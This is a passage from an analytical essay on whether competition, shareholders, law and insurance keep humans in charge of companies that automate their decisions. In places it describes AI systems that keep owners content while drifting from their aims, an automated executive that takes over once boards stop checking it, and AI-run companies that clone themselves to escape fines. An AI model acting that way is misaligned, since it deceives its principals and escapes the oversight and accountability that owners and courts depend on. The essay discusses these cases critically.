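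In their model, a shareholder gives harm to other people a weight λ between 0 and 1, compared with a weight of 1 on the company's profit. The company can earn a profit of π₁ while causing harm d, or a smaller profit of π₀ while causing none. The shareholder votes for the harmless option if

λ > (π₁ − π₀)/d.

In the two-firm game described earlier, when each firm bore a third of the losses it caused, dropping the human checks raised its profit by 1 and the public's losses by 4. A manager who maximised profit would therefore drop the checks, but a shareholder would vote to keep them if she gave the public's losses more than a quarter of the weight she gave her own profit.

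A takeover can remove a company's checks on automated decisions even when most shareholders want to keep them. Suppose the company is worth 100 per share with the checks and 150 without them. A bidder offers to buy any shares at 120, whether or not he wins control, and announces that if he does win, he will force out the remaining shareholders at 110. Each small shareholder knows that her own choice will hardly affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets 120 by selling and 110 by holding on. If it fails, she has still sold for 120 and can buy back at 100. So she sells, and so does everyone else, including those who would have voted to keep the checks.

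Nobody makes the opposite bid, because a buyer who paid 150 for a company without checks and then restored them would own a company worth 100. Hart and Zingales call this one-way pressure "amoral drift". They add that legal changes and poison pills have largely ended bids to remove checks in the United States. But the drift can continue if directors believe they must maximise the share price, which Hart and Zingales think is a mistake.

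Hart and Zingales also question whether competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company can make 10 units at a cost of 8 each without causing harm, or at a cost of 6 each while causing harm of 40. At any price above 8, the harmless method reduces the owners' profit by 20, so they choose it only if λ is above 1/2. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the owners give up only 10 by refusing the harmful method, so they refuse it if λ is above 1/4.

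But at a price of 7 the harmless method loses money, so the owners can refuse the harmful one only by closing the company. This is much closer to what the argument from competition predicts than to a refutation of it. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that shareholders might choose the harmful method to keep the company open if closing it would hurt managers and workers.

### How shareholders vote on AI

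Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but these are usually requests that the board is free to ignore. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) counted 18 proposals about AI filed by the end of June 2026, of which 13 reached a ballot. They won 7.8% of the vote on average, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 24% (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2026 Proxy Season Review*, 2026).

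Alphabet, Amazon and Meta receive most of the AI proposals. At these companies, average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The most popular one in 2026 asked how AI and data centres would affect Amazon's climate targets, and won 18.4%. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee officially responsible for overseeing AI won only 3.7%.

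These totals understate outside shareholders' support, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes (52.9% at Alphabet). If Alphabet's founders cast all their votes against the audit committee proposal and every other shareholder voted, about 8% of the other votes were in favour. On the same assumptions, about two-thirds of the other votes supported a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote. Outside shareholders were willing to oppose the founders over who controls the company, but not over which committee supervises its AI.

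Voting at other companies follows a similar pattern. According to Mishra, the most popular governance proposals of 2026 asked companies to put all their directors up for election every year, and won an average of 82.7% of the vote. Shareholders seem more interested in being able to dismiss directors than in telling them how to do their jobs. The power to dismiss directors may not help shareholders if the directors have already lost real authority to software.

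The low support for AI proposals doesn't mean that shareholders want software in charge, because the proposals Mishra described were about data centres, privacy, misinformation and the workforce, not about who makes strategic decisions. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, says the results reflect shareholders' reluctance to override boards unless there is a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Companies also influence what shareholders get to vote on. In 2025, four of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude still reached the ballot. In 2026, after the US securities regulator stopped reviewing such exclusions, none of the seven that Amazon tried to exclude did.

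*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that investors increasingly expect boards to take responsibility for AI. Glass Lewis added the subject to its voting guidelines for 2025. It generally takes no position on how a board oversees AI unless something has gone wrong. If poor oversight has caused shareholders material harm, it may recommend voting against the directors responsible. The policy doesn't require directors to approve what the software decides, and it wouldn't penalize a board that automated its whole strategy if the company prospered.

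### Automated voting

Shareholders are also automating their decisions. A large fund manager votes at thousands of meetings a year, many within a few weeks in spring. Some investors automatically follow an advisory firm's recommendations. In January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using outside advisers for its US votes. The business planned to use an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse more than 3,000 meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers.

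Suppose a fund manager votes at 3,000 shareholder meetings with ten items each, and employs 20 analysts who can each study five items a day for 60 days. The analysts can study 6,000 of the 30,000 items. People still have formal authority over the other 24,000, but the software that recommends how to vote has most of the real authority. If companies also used software to write the plans they put to a vote, shareholders could approve a strategy that no person on either side had examined.

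### If the company still serves its owners

If a company automates all its decisions and its software does what the shareholders want, it isn't obvious what the shareholders have lost. Paul Christiano raised this question in 2021 in an exchange with Andrew Critch, who had imagined a "production web" of automated companies that no longer need people. They disagreed about three of the scenario's premises.

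Christiano saw no reason why automated companies should pursue production for its own sake. A company that served its shareholders could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce just as efficiently, while still paying out its profits. Competition affects how much a company earns, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the money.

Critch replied that no system serves its owners perfectly and that small errors can compound, as Scott Alexander had feared they would along a chain of automated companies. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If each decision preserved 99.99% of the owners' aims and the owners corrected the system after every hundred decisions, it would always preserve at least about 99% of their aims.

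The second premise is that competition makes boards give up these corrections. In Critch's account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The directors then find that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the software to go ahead without them. The software may even warn them that its decisions will serve them less well. The owners lose control because the software follows this instruction. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law makes it difficult.

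Christiano thought that such a system would be badly misaligned from the start. It would keep owners content with each decision while moving further from what they want, which he considered exactly the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. He asked why a well-aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. He also expected such an executive to return the company's resources when asked.

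The third premise is that companies that pursue only growth will outcompete those that also spend something on their owners. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too slow to matter. He estimated that an investor who saved 95% of her income while everyone else saved 99% would lose only about half her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, she would lose only about a third. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he feared that ruthless companies could get ahead early on, before anyone had agreed to restrain them.

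Another participant suggested that much of the disagreement was about how hard it is to check on the system. If a small team can check it in a few days, a company gains little by stopping the checks, at least for decisions as rare as acquisitions. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into building the system, competition gives boards a strong reason to stop, but then Christiano has a good case that the system was never close to aligned. Critch's story is most plausible for decisions so frequent that even short checks add up to a serious delay.

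If the owners of Christiano's well-aligned company can get their resources back by asking, they can still overturn the software's decisions, so the company isn't fully automated in the strict sense. Christiano and Critch agreed that such a company could do without human managers, but disagreed about whether its owners would keep the power to overrule it. Even if the owners kept that power, the company could serve them faithfully at the public's expense.

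### What owners would know

Shareholders also need information to use their power. Dwarkesh Patel expects automation to solve the agency problem inside the firm, because copies of a single AI chief executive would all have the same aims. But he expects the problem to get worse between the firm and its owners, because the AI running the company would know everything that happened in it, while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

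In Aghion and Tirole's model, α measures how closely an agent's aims match the owners'. Owners who know almost nothing and rely on a fully informed agent get about α times the value of their best choice. If α were 0.7 instead of 0.95, they would get about a quarter less. They might never notice, because each year's profit could look respectable and they wouldn't know what the alternatives were worth.

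Shareholders can get by today knowing little about a company, partly because other people know more. A finance director may resign in protest, or a rival may notice that the company is badly run and bid for it. A company without human managers would have fewer insiders to speak up. But its owners could have a second AI system read all its records, or test a copy of the AI chief executive on hypothetical decisions, which nobody can do with a person. They would need the right to inspect the system, and a shareholder with 0.01% of the company has little reason to pay for an inspection that mostly benefits other shareholders.

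### A company shielded from its investors

If shareholders were the main reason companies cut corners, a company whose shareholders had little power should find it easier to avoid doing so. Anthropic, the AI developer, is close to being such a company. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that, under its filing to go public, outside investors would have almost no control. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote.

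Hart and Zingales list special voting shares and a board of like-minded people among the methods for founders who want their company to pursue more than profit. Anthropic uses a version of each. Yet in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited that decision, according to The Next Web.

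Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* in February that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. *Time* also reported that the new policy still promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

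If that explanation is accurate, pressure from rivals was enough to change the company's policy without any threat from shareholders' votes. That would fit Giroud and Mueller's finding that competition constrains managers even when shareholders can't. But critics have reason to be cautious about a company's account of its own motives, and investors can apply pressure without voting. Anthropic needs enormous amounts of capital; the Associated Press put its share offering in November at about $81 billion. Investors with no control can still refuse to buy shares in a company that might pause, and are more likely to refuse if its rivals won't pause. In such an industry, pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from rivals.

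The timing also limits what the case can show, since Anthropic was still a private company in February and its October filing doesn't reveal how much influence its earlier investors had. The founders' votes let them keep a costly promise against investors' wishes, but don't stop them from abandoning it if they change their minds. A more durable promise would need someone outside the company who could enforce it.

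The case concerns a safety commitment, not automated management. People at Anthropic decided to drop the commitment, and nothing in the case suggests that competition was pushing them to hand such decisions to software. Pausing development could set an AI company back months relative to its rivals, while having directors review a major decision might set it back a few days.

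## What law, liability and insurance require of human decision-makers

A company's founders can't drop a legal requirement to keep people in charge the way they can drop a promise. The fourth premise of the argument from competition is that law does not stop firms from automating their decisions. This is formally false for most companies, because company law already requires human directors. But it may still be largely true in practice, since directors usually break no rule by following software's advice nearly every time.

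### Who may direct a company

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board must manage a corporation or direct its management, and each director "shall be a natural person" (a human being). California and Nevada have the same requirement, as *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* points out, and Nevada extends it to officers such as the chief executive. A Delaware corporation also can't merge with another company until its board approves the deal by resolution. Fully automating a merger decision, in the strict sense, is therefore unlawful because people have to vote on it.

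Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only that a company have "at least one director who is a natural person", so other companies can fill the remaining seats. A German stock corporation has two boards, one to run the business and one to appoint and supervise the first. Every member of either board must be a natural person with full legal capacity, which excludes software and also children.

Delaware's statute may have a gap. It lets a company's charter transfer some or all of the board's powers to another "person or persons", without specifying that they be "natural" persons. A founder could try to use this clause to replace the board with a second company run by software. A court might well treat that as an evasion of the rule that directors must be natural persons, but the clause's wording alone doesn't settle the matter.

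Some lawyers would drop the rule that company directors must be natural persons. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that AI directors could help companies in ways that human directors can't, and that the usual justifications for the rule fail. But deterrence is hard to dismiss as a justification. A court can make a human director pay damages, ban him from running companies or send him to prison, and that prospect may make him careful, whereas software has no money or liberty of its own to lose.

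### How far directors may rely on software

*AI In The C-Suite* (2026), a law journal article, quotes a Delaware provision under which directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The article asks how this applies to AI. A language model is not an officer or an employee, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a person. But a finance director can present the model's forecast in her own report, and the board can then rely on her. The provision therefore gives boards a reason to keep at least one person between themselves and the software.

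Directors can rely on what others tell them only within limits. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, an American company that leased railway wagons, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute presentation from the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1985 that they had been grossly negligent, and the parties settled for $23.5 million. A court would take much the same view of a board that approved an AI system's proposed acquisition with so little preparation. The directors would be at less risk of paying damages, however, because Delaware changed its law in 1986. A company's charter can now protect directors from damages for careless decisions made in good faith, and most large companies have adopted such a clause.

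A corporate charter can't waive directors' duty of oversight. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, and they may not knowingly ignore its warnings. If a company automates its pricing, its board must therefore set up a way to learn if the software starts breaking the law, but it doesn't have to review individual prices. Shareholders seldom win these cases because they have to show bad faith rather than poor supervision.

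English and German courts have asked for somewhat more. After Barings collapsed in 1995, an English judge disqualified three of the bank's directors and held that a director who delegates a task must still supervise whoever performs it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that managers who rely on legal advice must choose an independent, qualified adviser, provide all the facts, and check whether the advice is plausible. If courts apply the same test to software, a company will need directors who know its business well enough to recognise an implausible forecast.

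These duties may shrink as software improves. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, compares advanced AI with a spreadsheet, whose sums nobody expects an accountant to redo by hand. He argues that once software outperforms human tax specialists, directors could meet their duty by making sure it continues to do so, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. That is persuasive for tax returns, where a firm can compare thousands of results with known answers. A company that buys one rival a year has far less evidence, so its directors would have much weaker grounds for trusting the software without looking at its reasoning. Fagan also cites legal scholar Katja Langenbucher's view that boards must keep some discretion to overrule AI.

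### Software with a seat on the board

A few companies have announced AI board members, but these systems have less power than their titles imply. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) traces the practice to 2014, when the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave a program called Vital a place on its board. The firm said it would not make an investment unless Vital's analysis supported it. This gave Vital something close to a veto, but people still proposed the investments and could have changed the policy.

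In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, brought in a system called Aiden Insight. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes it as a "non-voting board observer", though Kole refers to it as a board member. IHC (2024) said that the system would analyse data and assess risks for the directors. Aiden Insight thus has no formal authority, and its real authority depends on how often the directors form a view without it.

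Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna, a state fund that owns much of the country's oil, mining, railway and energy industries, went further. It announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a neural network called SKAI had joined its board as an independent member with voting rights. The network draws on the board's decisions since 2008, among other documents. According to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election in September 2025 and the end of the year. It did not sit on the committees that examine audits and appointments before the board votes on them.

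SKAI had one of eight votes on the fund's board, which decides by simple majority. Unless the chairman has a casting vote, SKAI could change a result only when exactly four of the other seven members were in favour. This would happen about 27% of the time if each of the seven voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way. Real boards split that evenly far less often. The government is the fund's only shareholder and can remove any member early. A 2026 draft share-listing document, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

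The vote is probably the least important part of the arrangement, because the fund also uses AI to process information for the board and prepare recommendations, which affects all eight votes. If directors came to rely on one system for both board papers and recommendations, that system would have considerable authority even without a seat.

### Companies with no human members

Company law contains at least one possible way to avoid having human decision-makers. Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs) rather than corporations. An LLC's owners, called members, can write almost any rules into its operating agreement, and it needs no board. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to use this freedom to put software in control. A person forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns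 as its only member. The LLC still exists, and the program can have it own property and sign contracts.

The resignation is the weak point, because a model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Fagan thinks the operating agreement can override this rule, since the model law doesn't list it among the rules that members can't change. He finds other forms of business less promising. Under another model law, a corporation's shareholders can unanimously abolish its board, but they then control the company themselves. A partnership has traditionally needed at least two partners, so it probably couldn't outlast their departure. Fagan considers the LLC the surest way to create an entity without human managers, but he thinks the law probably prohibits such entities.

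A memberless LLC would also have to deal with institutions that want to know who controls it. American banks, for example, must identify a person who controls a company before opening its account. Bayern's company could avoid banks by holding only cryptocurrency, but it would then struggle to rent a warehouse or employ staff.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments would be unable to stop such companies. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can quickly move its registration if one government becomes stricter, and governments that earn fees from registrations have a reason to attract it. LoPucki expected entities run by algorithms to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. In March 2025, the US Treasury dropped a requirement for domestic companies to report their human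 owners, which strengthens LoPucki's point that governments often don't know who controls companies.

Fagan worries about software with no traceable owner. Suppose two automated services prepare tax returns equally well, but nobody knows who owns one of them, so it pays no tax on its profits and can charge less. He suggests that services with known owners could decline as a result. The advantage may take a long time to matter. If both services earn 12% a year on their capital and reinvest everything left after tax, a 21% tax reduces the taxed service's growth by about 2.5 percentage points a year. An ownerless service that began with 1% of the market would need roughly 200 years to reach half, unless its lower prices drew customers away faster.

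Fagan proposes giving ownerless software an owner. If a program sits on a company's server, that company should own it. If it runs on rented computers and nobody can trace it, the first person to gain access and take custody should own it and be responsible for its tax bill. If doing so would cost more than the program is worth, the government could offer a bounty. These proposals depend on someone being able to break into the program, which might take years if it is well encrypted.

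Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that companies run by AI could hold corporate rights and escape accountability by cloning themselves. For instance, a company facing a large fine might leave the debt with the original and carry on business through the copy. Courts can already pursue a business that continues under a new name, or make an owner pay a company's debts in cases of abuse, but both remedies depend on finding an owner or some assets within the court's reach.

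### Decisions that need a person

Other rules require human involvement in particular decisions, whoever runs the company. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when a bank refuses a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people contest the decision and have a human intervene. For many loans, then, the regulation guarantees a later review on request rather than a human check in the sense used here.

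In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her, and the agency replied that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee who merely passes on a score therefore doesn't count as the decision-maker. The ruling comes close to requiring that a person have real authority over a decision before it counts as human.

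Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes software that screens job applicants or assesses individuals' credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

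The US market access rule requires brokers that send orders to stock exchanges to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. It does not require a person to approve each order. Brokers must control these systems directly, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges that it had broken this and other rules. Regulators have made people responsible for the limits and let software handle individual trades that happen too fast for a person to check.

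| Rule | Decisions covered | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, EU data protection | Significant decisions about individuals | In many cases, intervene if the individual asks |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Understand, override and stop the system |
| US market access rule | Orders sent to stock exchanges | Set the limits and answer for them |
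| Delaware company law | Mergers, among others | Vote, as directors |

Only the last row concerns strategy. The first two rules don't require a European retailer to have a person approve its software's choice of which countries to enter, but they do require a person's approval when the same software rejects a job applicant. Lawmakers wrote those rules to protect people from companies, and expanding into Poland doesn't threaten anyone's rights the way refusing a loan does.

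### Who pays for the damage

Liability can give a firm a reason to keep its checks even where no rule requires them. In the two-firm game described earlier, the firms kept their checks once they bore more than half of the losses they caused. Courts can raise that share by refusing to let a company blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply to a much larger mistake.

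From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. The rules don't cover purely commercial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The law hardly needs to intervene in many strategic decisions, because a company that makes a bad one, such as overpaying for a rival, bears almost the entire loss itself. Liability matters more when a strategy harms outsiders, as when a firm launches a dangerous product or lets its software fix prices with a competitor's. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If software could cause $20 million of damage and the company running it has $2 million, the company bears at most a tenth of the loss, so its owners might reasonably decide that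 checks on the software aren't worth the money.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability, depending on how insurers set premiums. Suppose a firm would gain 3 by dropping its checks but raise its expected liability by 4, so it keeps them. If an insurer then agrees to pay 80% of any claim, for a premium that doesn't depend on the checks, the firm's share of the extra liability falls to 0.8 and it gains by dropping them. If the insurer instead inspects the firm and charges 3.2 more to cover unchecked decisions, dropping the checks again costs the firm 4, so it keeps them.

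Several insurers have responded by seeking to limit cover for AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point.

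Insurers have reason to worry about many clients using the same model. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million every year. If they all rely on one system with a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the system fails.

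An exclusion makes the firm bear its own losses again, so a firm with plenty of assets has more reason to supervise its software. But a broad exclusion like Berkley's removes cover whether or not a person approved the decision, so it doesn't reward good supervision. A director who loses cover for anything involving AI may also insist on much more caution than the company's shareholders would like. Cover that depends on good controls would do more to encourage supervision. A few specialist insurers have begun to sell policies for AI errors, some after testing the client's system, but the market is still small.

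### When the required person only signs

The most common objection to all these rules is that companies will comply in name only. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers often accepted a machine's mistakes, and a law can't make a tired reviewer alert. Such a law could even make things worse if a worthless signature reassures customers or leaves the signer to take the blame.

Courts have some experience of telling real human involvement from a formality. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. Under this ruling and the SCHUFA ruling, a European company can't satisfy Article 22 merely by employing someone to click "approve". The Trans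 Union case shows that an American court can also look at how long directors spent on a decision and what they had read.

Such cases are rare, however, and they usually begin with someone who knows that a decision has harmed them. A rejected borrower or a dismissed driver has a reason to demand the records. When a board approves its software's strategy without reading the analysis, nobody is notified, and if the strategy works, the shareholders have no reason to ask. Nominal oversight is therefore much harder to detect in strategic decisions than in decisions about individuals.

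Even a nominal director can be sued, so she may ask questions when the company's position becomes dangerous, and she has the formal authority to stop the software. Regulators could test whether human oversight works by slipping a few deliberately flawed proposals into a bank's approval queue and counting how many its staff catch, much as airports test their security screeners with fake weapons. If reviewers catch only 5%, the bank can't plausibly call the review effective.

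### Moving to looser rules

LoPucki raises the other serious objection, that companies will move to wherever the law demands least. There is good evidence that legal differences affect where companies register. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark had to accept a company that its Danish owners had registered in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Tens of thousands of continental businesses, many of them German, then registered in Britain, and in 2008 Germany introduced a company form that needs only €1 of capital. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners, after Tesla had left for Texas and other companies had threatened to follow.

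Two governments now propose to let software manage companies. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company" within a supervised 30-month trial. An AI agent would run the company's daily affairs. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide which companies to admit. Each company would have a single owner, which must be a Delaware business entity and be able to shut the agent down. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November 2026.

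In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, John Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argue that without such an entity, businesses run by AI will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Under their plan, the owner must keep the company adequately capitalised, and the company must log its activities and warn its trading partners that it is a test. Officials can suspend the company, and the plan excludes banking. Neither author is neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the project with the state.

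The owner would not be liable for the company's debts except in cases such as fraud, wilful lawbreaking or too little capital. How much of a loss the company could bear therefore depends almost entirely on how much capital the committee demands. If its software could cause $20 million of damage, the company would need $10 million to bear half the loss, which is the threshold in the two-firm game. The trial might show whether officials can set capital requirements sensibly, but outsiders could find this hard to judge because the draft would exempt many of the records from disclosure.

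Argentina has a bolder proposal. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to reform company law on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It would allow a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots and with no need for human shareholders. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei presented this alongside unregulated AI and competitive taxes, so he was clearly hoping to attract business. Yet the bill still keeps a human liable for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Argentina's presidency (Presidencia de la Nación) defended the plan against the historian Yuval Noah Harari by describing legal personhood as a well-tested way to give an organisation its own assets and put its legal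 relationships in one place.

These proposals support LoPucki's prediction that governments will compete, but little money is at stake so far. The Innovation Attorney suggests that Delaware's income from company registrations, more than $2 billion a year, might push legislators to make the new form permanent too soon. If 100,000 AI companies each paid the state $300 a year, they would bring in $30 million, or 1.5% of $2 billion. A scandal that made ordinary corporations doubt Delaware's courts could easily cost the state more than that.

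Moving a company's registration also changes only the rules that depend on where it is registered. A Buenos Aires company that scores Germans' credit must follow EU data protection rules, and one that sends orders to the New York Stock Exchange must use a broker that obeys the market access rule. The AI Act covers foreign companies whose systems' output people use in the EU. An airline can't avoid Europe's two-pilot rule by changing its charter. Because these rules bind every competitor in the market, no firm loses business by complying. Firms in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would have reason to support such a rule.

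Governments can loosen market rules too. The EU postponed Article 14 partly because businesses complained about the cost, and Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most automated decisions about individuals, as long as firms offer safeguards such as human intervention on request. But a government that relaxes these rules exposes its own residents to the consequences, so it has less to gain from undercutting its neighbours than a government that registers lightly supervised companies, where most of the consequences may fall on people abroad.

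Strategic decisions are the least protected, because the rules on boards depend on where a company is registered, and hardly any rules that depend on where it does business apply to strategy. Mergers are a partial exception. American and European competition authorities review large deals by companies that do enough business in their territory, wherever those companies are registered. They could ask the buyer to name the people who examined the deal and show what those people had read. A buyer that had moved its registration to a more permissive country would still have to answer.
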